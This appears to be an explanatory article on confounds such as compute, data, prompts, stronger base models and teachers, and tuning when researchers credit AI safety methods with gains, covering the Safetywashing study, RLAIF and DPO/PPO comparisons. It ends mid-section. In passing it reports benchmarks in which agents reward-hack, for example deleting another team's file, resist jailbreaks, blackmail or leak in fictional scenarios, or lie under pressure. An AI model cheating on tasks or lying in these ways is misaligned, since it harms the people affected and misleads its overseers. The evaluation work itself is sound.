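# Controlling for compute, data and prompts when crediting AI safety methods with gains

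## What it takes to credit a safety method with a gain

AI safety methods are techniques for making an AI system less likely to cause harm. Some change how a developer trains the system, and others change how the developer prompts it, steers it while it runs or checks its output. To test a method, researchers usually pick a behaviour they want less of, such as helping with a dangerous request or stating something false, and measure how often it occurs with and without the method. If the rate falls, they credit the method with the difference.

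Crediting a safety method with a gain is a causal claim that the outcome would have been worse without the method if everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe both cases in one model, because a model either has had the training or has not. Researchers therefore compare the new method with a baseline condition. This comparison supports the causal claim only to the extent that the two conditions match in everything except the method. Any other difference between them that could explain the difference in results is called a confound.

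A little notation helps here. Write H(method, conditions) for the rate of harmful responses, where the conditions are the data, the computing budget, the prompt and so on. Suppose a developer compares the old method under conditions A with the new method under conditions B. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

H(old, A) − H(new, B) = [H(old, A) − H(old, B)] + [H(old, B) − H(new, B)]

Only the right-hand bracket is the gain due to the method. The left-hand bracket is the gain that the change of conditions would have produced with the old method. It may be zero or the entire gain, and the reported number alone isn't enough to tell which.

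### How developers make a language model, and what they spend

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how one is developed. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict that text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

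Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score responses as those people would, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. When an AI model supplies the preferences instead, the method is called RLAIF. Much safety training happens in these stages, though some methods also involve pretraining.

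Developers count data in tokens and training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token, and running the finished model, called inference, takes two. Inference compute therefore grows with the length of each answer and the number of answers the system generates.

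Training stages differ enormously in how much compute they use. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) calculated the compute used to train OLMo 2, an openly documented model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, pretraining took 1.64 × 10²³ FLOPs and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 2.97 × 10¹⁹, about 5,500 times less. Everything after pretraining and its follow-up stage came to roughly half a percent of the total. The developer could have run SFT five times and raised the total by less than a tenth of a percent. Two models with "similar training compute" can therefore differ greatly in how much safety training they received, so a fair comparison has to match compute at the stage where the method is applied.

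### Five confounds

Extra compute is the most obvious alternative explanation for a gain. A new method often adds a training stage that the baseline lacks, and using the same compute in some other way might have helped as much. Counting training examples can miss this extra compute. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses rollouts, which are responses the model generates during training. In the OLMo 2 budget, the rollout phase took 86 percent of all compute used after pretraining and its follow-up stage.

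New methods also tend to come with more or cleaner data. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues re-examined five methods for training models to state fewer falsehoods. One of them, FactAlign, had a published gain of 24.8 points on a factuality score. When its developers left the general-purpose examples out of the training data, the gain became a loss of 0.41, so the new training objective produced no gain without that data. Developers often don't run this check. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the developers of PaLM, a Google model, suspected that better data explained its lead over rivals but had not run the experiments to show it.

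Prompts can also produce a gain if the test condition includes carefully written instructions while the baseline gets only the question. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, because it teaches a model what form of answer the test expects. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models on reasoning tasks largely disappeared after both were adapted to the test.

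A stronger model is a confound whether it is the starting point of training, the teacher that writes the examples, or the judge that grades the answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning and found that many of the effects appear only if the pretrained model already does well on the task. On harder tasks, the models learned little from the same techniques. Such a gain depends on both the technique and the model, so a developer who applies the technique to another model may see no gain.

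Finally, one condition may draw more samples at inference. Best-of-n sampling does this explicitly, returning whichever of n responses a reward model scores highest, but retries and majority votes also use extra samples. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 30 percent of the time, and an ideal filter finds a harmless response whenever one is available. With four independent samples, the filter fails only when all four are harmful, so the rate of harmful responses falls to 0.8 percent (0.3 to the fourth power) without any change to the model.

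### Lipton and Steinhardt on the sources of gains

Other machine learning research has the same problem. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) was the first widely read statement of it in the deep-learning era. Among four bad habits of the field, it lists the failure to identify where an empirical gain comes from. Researchers propose several changes at once, report one improved number and leave the reader to assume that every change was necessary. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain, and sometimes it was one that the paper barely discussed, such as better data preparation or longer tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an earlier warning from a 2009 study of search-engine research, which found that paper after paper beat the same weak baselines and the improvements never added up to much.

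*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a type of network from 1997, with two of the newer designs that had outscored it at predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. On a standard collection of news text, the published scores were 65.4 for the recurrent highway network, 64.0 for a design found by automated search, and 69.0 for an earlier LSTM of similar size. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs 24 million parameters and used the same automatic tuner to choose their hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. The highway network improved to 62.2 and the machine-designed network to 59.7, but the LSTM did best, at 58.3.

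Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had originally tuned their own design more than its rivals, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Even without bad faith, developers can work on tuning their own method for months and the baseline for an afternoon. If two methods are equally good and their scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 settings will beat a single arbitrary setting by about 3.7 points on average. A researcher who tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline should therefore expect to find a "gain" of that size.

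Using identical settings for both conditions can still favor one of them. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it, with nine refinements. The methods needed different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the network. In one experiment, the best values for plain LoRA and one refinement differed by a factor of ten, so any shared value would have handicapped one of them. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, all ten performed within 1 to 2 percent of one another. Of 64 earlier papers on such refinements, 46 had reported results at one fixed learning rate.

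To rule out an under-tuned baseline as the source of a gain, researchers need to tune the baseline too and publish the results. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes training models on problems at the edge of their ability, does this for two of its baselines. Neither exceeded about 35 percent accuracy at any of the six learning rates tested, well below the new method. The check used a single random seed, but it makes under-tuning a poor explanation for the gap.

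The 2012 paper on image recognition that set off the deep-learning boom combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt, considering objections to their own standards, grant that the result was so large and the experiments so expensive that those tests were perhaps not worth waiting for. This reasoning applies less well to safety methods. A developer could adopt the image recogniser whole, but a safety method usually has to be moved to another model with other data, so it matters a great deal which part produced the gain.

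### Baselines, ablations and the fourth cell

The quality of a baseline depends on the effort put into it, so copying one from an earlier publication is risky. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) describes an apparent gain of 9.0 points over accuracies stored in a model library, which became a loss of 3.9 points once the baseline models were retrained. Weak baselines can be the norm in a whole literature. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites an audit of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. The audit found that 60 of the papers understated how well the standard methods perform.

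Matching removes confounds by holding them equal. In a compute-matched comparison, both conditions get the same computing budget, in a stated unit. In a data-matched comparison, they train on the same amount of data, or on the same prompts or examples. Amatya and colleagues instead matched the base model and the scoring for the five factuality methods, whose published gains were not comparable because they came from different base models, data, tests, judges and metrics. The team used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then scored the results with the same judge and fact-checking procedure. None substantially outperformed the same model without factuality training. One method ranked first for precision on biographies, but its typical answer was a single sentence with 0.4 supported claims. However, the team trained each method only once, on smaller budgets than the original papers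 had used, so a method that needs long training would look weak.

In an ablation, researchers start with the complete pipeline, remove or replace one component, and measure the change. This is the usual way to divide credit among the components, but it can mislead even when the measurements are perfect. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has a new safety method and a new, cleaner training set, and measures the rate of harmful responses in every combination.

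| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 30% | 15% |
| New method | 24% | 12% |

The rate falls by 18 points, from 30 percent with the old system to 12 percent with the new one. If the developer introduces the method first, the method lowers the rate from 30 to 24 percent, or 6 points, and the new data account for the other 12. If the developer introduces the data first, the data lower the rate from 30 to 15 percent, or 15 points, and the method accounts for the other 3. Both calculations are correct, because the method lowers the rate by 6 points with the old data and by 3 points with the new data. A researcher who reports a method's effect with "everything else the same" therefore has to specify what everything else is.

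Ablations don't settle how much of a gain to credit to each component when the components interact. Removing the method from the finished system reduces the 18-point gain by 3 points, and removing the data reduces it by 12, which leaves 3 points unattributed. Adding each component alone to the old system yields 6 and 15 points, or 21 in total, which is more than the whole improvement. Statisticians call this mismatch an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here, the data remove half of the harmful responses, which leaves fewer for the method to remove.

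In proportional terms, the method removes a fifth of the harmful responses with either data set, and the new data halve them with either method, so the order no longer matters. But the developer needs all four cells to know this. If the cell for the old method with the new data were missing, its value would be 18 percent if the effects add, making the method worth 6 points on the new data, or 15 percent if they multiply, making it worth 3. The other three cells are consistent with either possibility. The missing cell is easy to skip because it doesn't include the new method, but it is the proper baseline for anyone who intends to use the new data anyway.

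A factorial experiment runs every combination of its factors. Each two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so a method and the five confounds make 64. Researchers can instead run a well-chosen fraction of these, or hold most factors equal and cross only the two or three most likely to matter.

### Seeds and error bars

Measurements are also noisy because a test contains a limited number of prompts and training involves chance. The random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, determines things like the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

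Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much results differ between training runs with identical data and settings. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, five times per data set with different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73 to 82 percent across such runs. Randomness in how a model words its responses can add to this spread. The broader finding that fine-tuning lowers safety still held, because the harmfulness score rose substantially in every case. But a safety method with a true effect of 5 points could look useless or twice as good as it is, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe in the same way and found that the variation between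 runs was roughly twice the error that papers usually report, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

In the invented example, suppose the test has 440 prompts and the responses in each cell are independent. The 95 percent margin of error on the method's 3-point effect with the new data is then about 4.5 points either way, so the result is compatible with no effect. The 6-point effect with the old data has a margin of 5.9 points, so its interval barely excludes zero. The developer would need about 2,700 prompts in each cell to establish that the two effects differ. More prompts would not account for variation between training seeds, so the developer also has to train every cell several times.

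## Stronger base models that look safer: the Safetywashing study

Developers often introduce a new safety method along with a new model, which is usually more capable than the last one. To show that the new model is also safer, they report its score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. But if more capable models do better on that benchmark anyway, the score would have risen without the method. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem is. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety.

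### The capabilities score

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They collected scores on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They did this for 27 base models and 26 chat models (models with further training as assistants) and analysed the two groups separately. The calculation has four steps:

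1. Arrange the scores in a matrix B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are widely spread.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of benchmark weights (with squares that add up to 1) that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
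4. Give model i its weighted total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ, as its capabilities score.

A single capabilities score works well here because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others. The first component captured 70.8 percent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models. Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86, and Llama-3 8B Instruct, a model of similar size from the next generation, scored 1.10. Among base models, the score had a correlation of 0.965 with training compute.

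The team then scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where needed so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they computed the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score, which uses only the models' ranks. It is 1 if ranking the models by capability and by safety gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other.

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 with capabilities therefore ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

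### Which safety scores rise with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a higher safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
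| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a grading model prefers | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting automatically written jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

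These correlations are rough because they are based on only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95 percent intervals would run from about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA and from −0.06 to 0.64 for Discrim-Eval. Several models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A benchmark's subject doesn't reliably indicate how strongly its scores correlate with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that give enough information to answer and another set that don't. The correlation was 0.77 for the first set and −0.37 for the second. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics correlate with capability more than tests of how it behaves, but they advise measuring the correlation every time instead of relying on that distinction.

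The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, only because their accuracy differs. Across chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with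 MMLU accuracy. When the team used only the calibration error, the correlation fell to 0.20.

A researcher comparing two calibration techniques on one model can still use the Brier score, because the model's accuracy stays about the same. Holding the model constant would remove the capability confound from most safety comparisons, but Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of doing so would last. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, and later work moved away from them.

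### Residuals from a capability trend

When the model has changed, a researcher can estimate how much of the gain capability would have produced by itself. A correlation isn't enough for this, because it gives the strength of the relationship and not its size in points. The researcher needs the trend. Let c be a model's capabilities score and S its safety score. The first step is to fit a straight line through models that did not use the new method:

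Ŝ = a + b·c

The residual, S − Ŝ, is the part of the new model's score that the trend does not predict. In this invented example, fitting the line to models A to E gives Ŝ = 52 + 3c.

| Model | Capabilities score | Safety score | Trend predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 41 | 40 | +1 |
| B | −2 | 44 | 46 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| E | 4 | 63 | 64 | −1 |
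| New model, new method | 3 | 65 | 61 | +4 |

Suppose C was the developer's previous model. The developer can truthfully announce a gain of 13 points, but the trend predicts 9 of them for any model with a capabilities score of 3. That leaves 4 points for the method, and even those could be ordinary variation between models, because with five models the 95 percent prediction interval extends about 7 points either side of the predicted 61.

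If a safety score falls with capability, as resistance to sycophancy did, the raw comparison understates the method's effect. With a slope of −3, the trend would predict 43 for the new model. If the new model matched its predecessor's 52, it would be 9 points above the trend, although the raw gain would be zero.

In both cases, the trend line estimates how the new base model would score with the old method, which is the missing result in a two-by-two comparison of methods and base models. A developer who can afford to train that model should do so, because models with equal capabilities scores can differ in many other ways.

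### Objections on the forum post

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the study on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety researchers. A commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have received more safety training. In that case, a correlation across released models combines the effects of capability and safety training. The commenter added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety interventions.

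This objection also applies to the residual. In the example, the trend adds 3 points per unit of capability. If one of those 3 points came from safety training, capability would explain only 6 of the 13 points, leaving 7 for the method. The residual of 4 is still meaningful as a comparison with the usual practice of the time, which includes whatever safety training other developers were already doing.

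In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The correlations were meant as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models improve. The method makes most sense, adamk wrote, among models built with the same mix of training techniques, or even within one family.

The base models provide a partial check because they haven't been through the later stages of training, where most safety training happens. TruthfulQA's correlation was 0.70 among base models and 0.81 among chat models, and sycophancy's was −0.66 and −0.67. Extra safety training in the later stages therefore can't be the main explanation for these two results, although developers of stronger base models may still have cleaned their pretraining data more carefully.

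Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the use of correlation at all. A benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability, and a rank correlation can be perfect when the scores barely differ. If the slope in the example were 0.2 instead of 3, an increase of 3 in the capabilities score would predict a gain of 0.6 points, and a targeted method that added 10 points would stand out. adamk largely accepted this, saying that when scores vary little across models of different capability, a safety intervention will usually produce a disproportionately large improvement, even if the correlation is high. But scores can also vary little because the benchmark is poor.

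### Re-measurements in 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and its authors expected some correlations to change. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with MMLU and a harder science exam. Capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This weakened to −0.16 when the team added newer models, for a total of 40. Capability's correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 on 41 models. Both changes were within the margin of error, so they don't establish a trend over time.

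The same study supports shash42's concern about the choice of models. Among the first seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between correctly recognising harmless agent behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

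Wang and colleagues also used residuals to test whether safety benchmarks share anything besides capability. They ranked the models on two benchmarks, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. For AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and the jailbreak test, the correlation was 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for several models coming from one developer. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but the result shows that residuals can contain information about safety.

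A raw correlation can also disappear once the comparison is narrower. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so a model was no safer in the languages where it was unusually accurate. But subtracting the averages also removes every overall difference between models, so this result can't rule out an effect of general capability.

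*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents are inclined to take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two responses. It concluded that capability and safety are largely decoupled. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation could also be this low if more capable models were riskier by default but received enough extra safety training to offset the risk.

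TruthfulQA's close link to capability led Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) to develop *The MASK Benchmark*, which aims to separate honesty from accuracy. They gave each model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believed. A statement that contradicted the model's own belief counted as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because MASK counts a model as not lying when it has no consistent belief about the fact, which favours models that know less.

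### Comparing developers' models

Released models differ in more than capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer was associated with about 34 percent of the remaining variation in the models' ranks on the blackmail and leaking test, and 57 percent on the jailbreak test. This association alone does not establish that the better developers' safety methods caused the difference.

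The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows why the data can't support that. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

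These differences are far too large to be noise, and they matter to anyone choosing an agent. But the models differ in base model, pretraining data, training compute and fine-tuning, and some may have learned from examples written by a stronger model. Even with a complete list of these factors for all 20 models, 20 results are too few to separate the effects of 20 or more factors. The developer's name doesn't identify a method either, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 54.8 points apart, more than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7.

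To credit one of its methods with a low rate of cheating, OpenAI would need to train a second version of GPT-6.2 Astra without that method, keep everything else the same, and run both versions through the 25 scenarios.

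## Stronger teachers in training on AI feedback

Training two versions from one base model removes any difference between base models, but a stronger model can still influence the comparison through the training data. This often happens in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic researchers introduced RLAIF in 2022 to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful responses. Other developers adopted it to make open models follow instructions better, and reported substantial gains over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the preference training caused these gains.

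### Teacher, critic and evaluator

Sharma and colleagues' version of RLAIF has three steps:

1. A teacher model writes responses to some prompts, and the developer uses these responses for SFT.
2. For other prompts, the developer collects two responses each, and a critic model picks the better one.
3. The developer trains the fine-tuned model on these preferences.

An evaluator model then compares the finished model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. One strong model can fill all three roles.

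For the third step, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities of a response under the model in training and the SFT model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss then falls whenever the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. This can happen even if both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good responses.

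The confound was that the teacher was weaker than the critic. GPT-3.5 had written the responses in popular SFT data sets such as ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while the stronger GPT-4 gave the feedback. The RLAIF condition therefore differed from the SFT baseline by having both preference training and information from GPT-4.

### Giving the baseline the stronger teacher

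Sharma and colleagues used the same set of about 46,000 ShareGPT prompts in every condition. The SFT baseline trained on responses to all of them. The RLAIF condition used 10 percent for SFT and the other 90 percent for feedback, because Llama 7B had improved little when SFT used more than a tenth of the data. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The evaluator compared each trained model's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval with answers from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model wins.

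With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than 10 points. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback, which gained much less. The team then had GPT-4 write the SFT examples as well, which filled in the two-by-two comparison:

| Teacher | SFT only | SFT, then GPT-4 feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The usual baseline | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
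| GPT-4 | Matches or beats GPT-3.5 SFT with feedback | Little or no further gain |

The old method with the new source of information (the bottom-left cell) matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from the preference step are "virtually entirely due to" the weaker teacher, but the table supports a slightly narrower claim. GPT-4's feedback did improve models that had learned from GPT-3.5, so preference training was one way to pass on some of GPT-4's ability. But copying GPT-4's answers worked at least as well, and feedback added little after that. Copying may also take less compute, because a critic has to read two responses to label a pair.

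The comparison uses the same prompts for both methods but doesn't match compute. One pass of DPO over a prompt takes roughly 2.7 times the compute of one pass of SFT, assuming responses of equal length, because DPO trains on two responses and also runs the frozen SFT model on both. The SFT runs lasted three to nine passes, and the DPO runs lasted three. By that estimate, the full RLAIF pipeline used between 0.9 and 2.5 times the training compute of SFT alone, so a lack of training compute is unlikely to explain why RLAIF did not outperform SFT alone.

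Tuning is a more serious concern. The team tried three learning rates for SFT but fixed both the learning rate and β for DPO. Better settings might have produced some of the missing gain. On the other hand, the team built each preference pair from one teacher response and one SFT model response, because this worked better than the usual method of taking both from the SFT model.

In a later version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a reward model and rollouts. With Mistral 7B as the starting model and GPT-3.5 as the teacher, PPO added at most 3.4 points across five settings, compared with 14.4 for DPO. The team suspected that its limited computing budget had reduced PPO's gains, so this is weak evidence about what PPO can do.

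### The choice of base model

To find out why Llama 7B gained so little, the team trained each of two models twice, once on preference pairs containing its own responses and once on pairs containing the other model's.

| Base model | Pairs with Llama 7B's responses | Pairs with Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model moved the win rate by 23.5 points with either data set, while changing the data moved it by 2.6 points with either base model, which is about the size of the sampling error. Llama 7B's poor result therefore didn't come mainly from uninformative preference data. However, these final win rates include any lead Mistral 7B had before the feedback, so they can't show by themselves how much more Mistral 7B learned from it.

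### A bandit model of the result

Sharma and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a bandit problem, in which a model repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and each action has a reward. There are 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One new policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The other learns a reward function r from 500,000 labelled pairs of the student's own choices, then reweights the student:

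new probability of a ∝ student's probability of a × e^(r(a)/β), with β = 0.1

Imitation earned the higher average reward. To see why, suppose the student picks an excellent action once in a million tries and a mediocre one half the time, and the excellent action's reward is higher by 1. Reweighting multiplies the odds of the excellent action relative to the mediocre one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but the new policy still picks it only 4 percent as often. The 500,000 pairs would also contain the excellent action only about once, so the learned reward for it would be unreliable.

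This explains how feedback on a weak student's attempts can work less well than imitating a strong teacher, but it doesn't explain the bottom-right cell of the first table. In the bandit problem both choices come from the student, whereas in that cell every pair included a response from GPT-4. Feedback added almost nothing even though the preference data contained strong responses. Perhaps GPT-4's responses were so easy to tell from the student's that the model learned little from comparing them.

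### Limits of the AlpacaEval comparison

The critic and the evaluator were the same model, using the same prompt template. This should favour RLAIF, which trains on the preferences that the test measures, so its failure to beat SFT is more striking. But it could also favour SFT on GPT-4's responses if GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The Claude experiment has the same problem, because Claude was teacher, critic and evaluator. Scoring the models taught by GPT-4 with an unrelated evaluator would separate the two effects. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a separate judge so that a model could not score well just by having learned what the training judge rewards.

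AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions. Imitating good answers may teach this efficiently, but a safety method also has to make certain responses rare, and a rejected response is direct evidence of what to avoid. Sharma and colleagues say that AI feedback could still be a cheap way to induce safe behaviour. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that AI feedback performed comparably to human feedback on harmless dialogue, helpful dialogue and summarisation. It compared sources of preferences, so it doesn't show whether imitating the AI critic would have worked as well.

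Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, where other studies have documented gains over SFT. People asked to write thousands of answers may write short or careless ones, yet recognise a better answer when they see it. If so, human feedback too benefits from judgements that are better than the examples, but a developer can't close that gap just by asking the same people to write the examples. Comparing answers is also less work for people than writing them.

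### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

The teacher is only one component of preference training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) varied four others, starting from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks. DPO on the best of 14 preference data sets raised the average to 61.0, and PPO on the same data raised it to 62.2. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 62.8. Shifting the training prompts towards maths and coding lowered it to 62.4.

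In these steps, the best preference data with DPO added 4.2 points, PPO added 1.2 and the larger reward model added 0.6. As in any stepwise ablation, these gains could differ if the steps came in another order. The average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the data set, so the choice of data clearly mattered. But the data sets ranged in size from about 7,000 to 500,000 examples, so the differences in score reflect quantity as well as quality.

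The safety score, which combines a test of toxic text with a test of refusals, barely changed along this sequence, going from 91.8 to 92.7. A reader who saw only the overall average could easily credit PPO or the larger reward model with a substantial safety gain that didn't occur.

To compare algorithms, Ivison and colleagues trained DPO and PPO on identical preference data from five sources. PPO's overall advantage averaged 0.7 points, and its advantage in safety averaged 2.3. The safety scores for each source give a different impression:

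| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

PPO is safer than DPO on average only when Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) is included. Without it, PPO scores 0.2 points lower. Even on Chatbot Arena, PPO made the model less safe than the SFT model it started from, though it reduced safety less than DPO did. The comparison matches data but not compute, since PPO also generates responses during training.

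The damage also depends on the base model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with Chatbot Arena preferences to models that had matched after SFT but had seen different data at the end of pretraining. Across three tests of harmful requests, refusals fell by 9.1 points in the model trained on ordinary web text and by 6.8 points in the one trained on safety-related text. The difference of 2.3 points had a standard deviation of 0.4 across three seeds. Two models that behave alike before preference training can therefore still respond to it differently.

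### Controlled comparisons on safety

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether responses from a stronger model help with safety. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then applied DPO with the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied which model wrote the responses. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote all the responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. They then sent the trained models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

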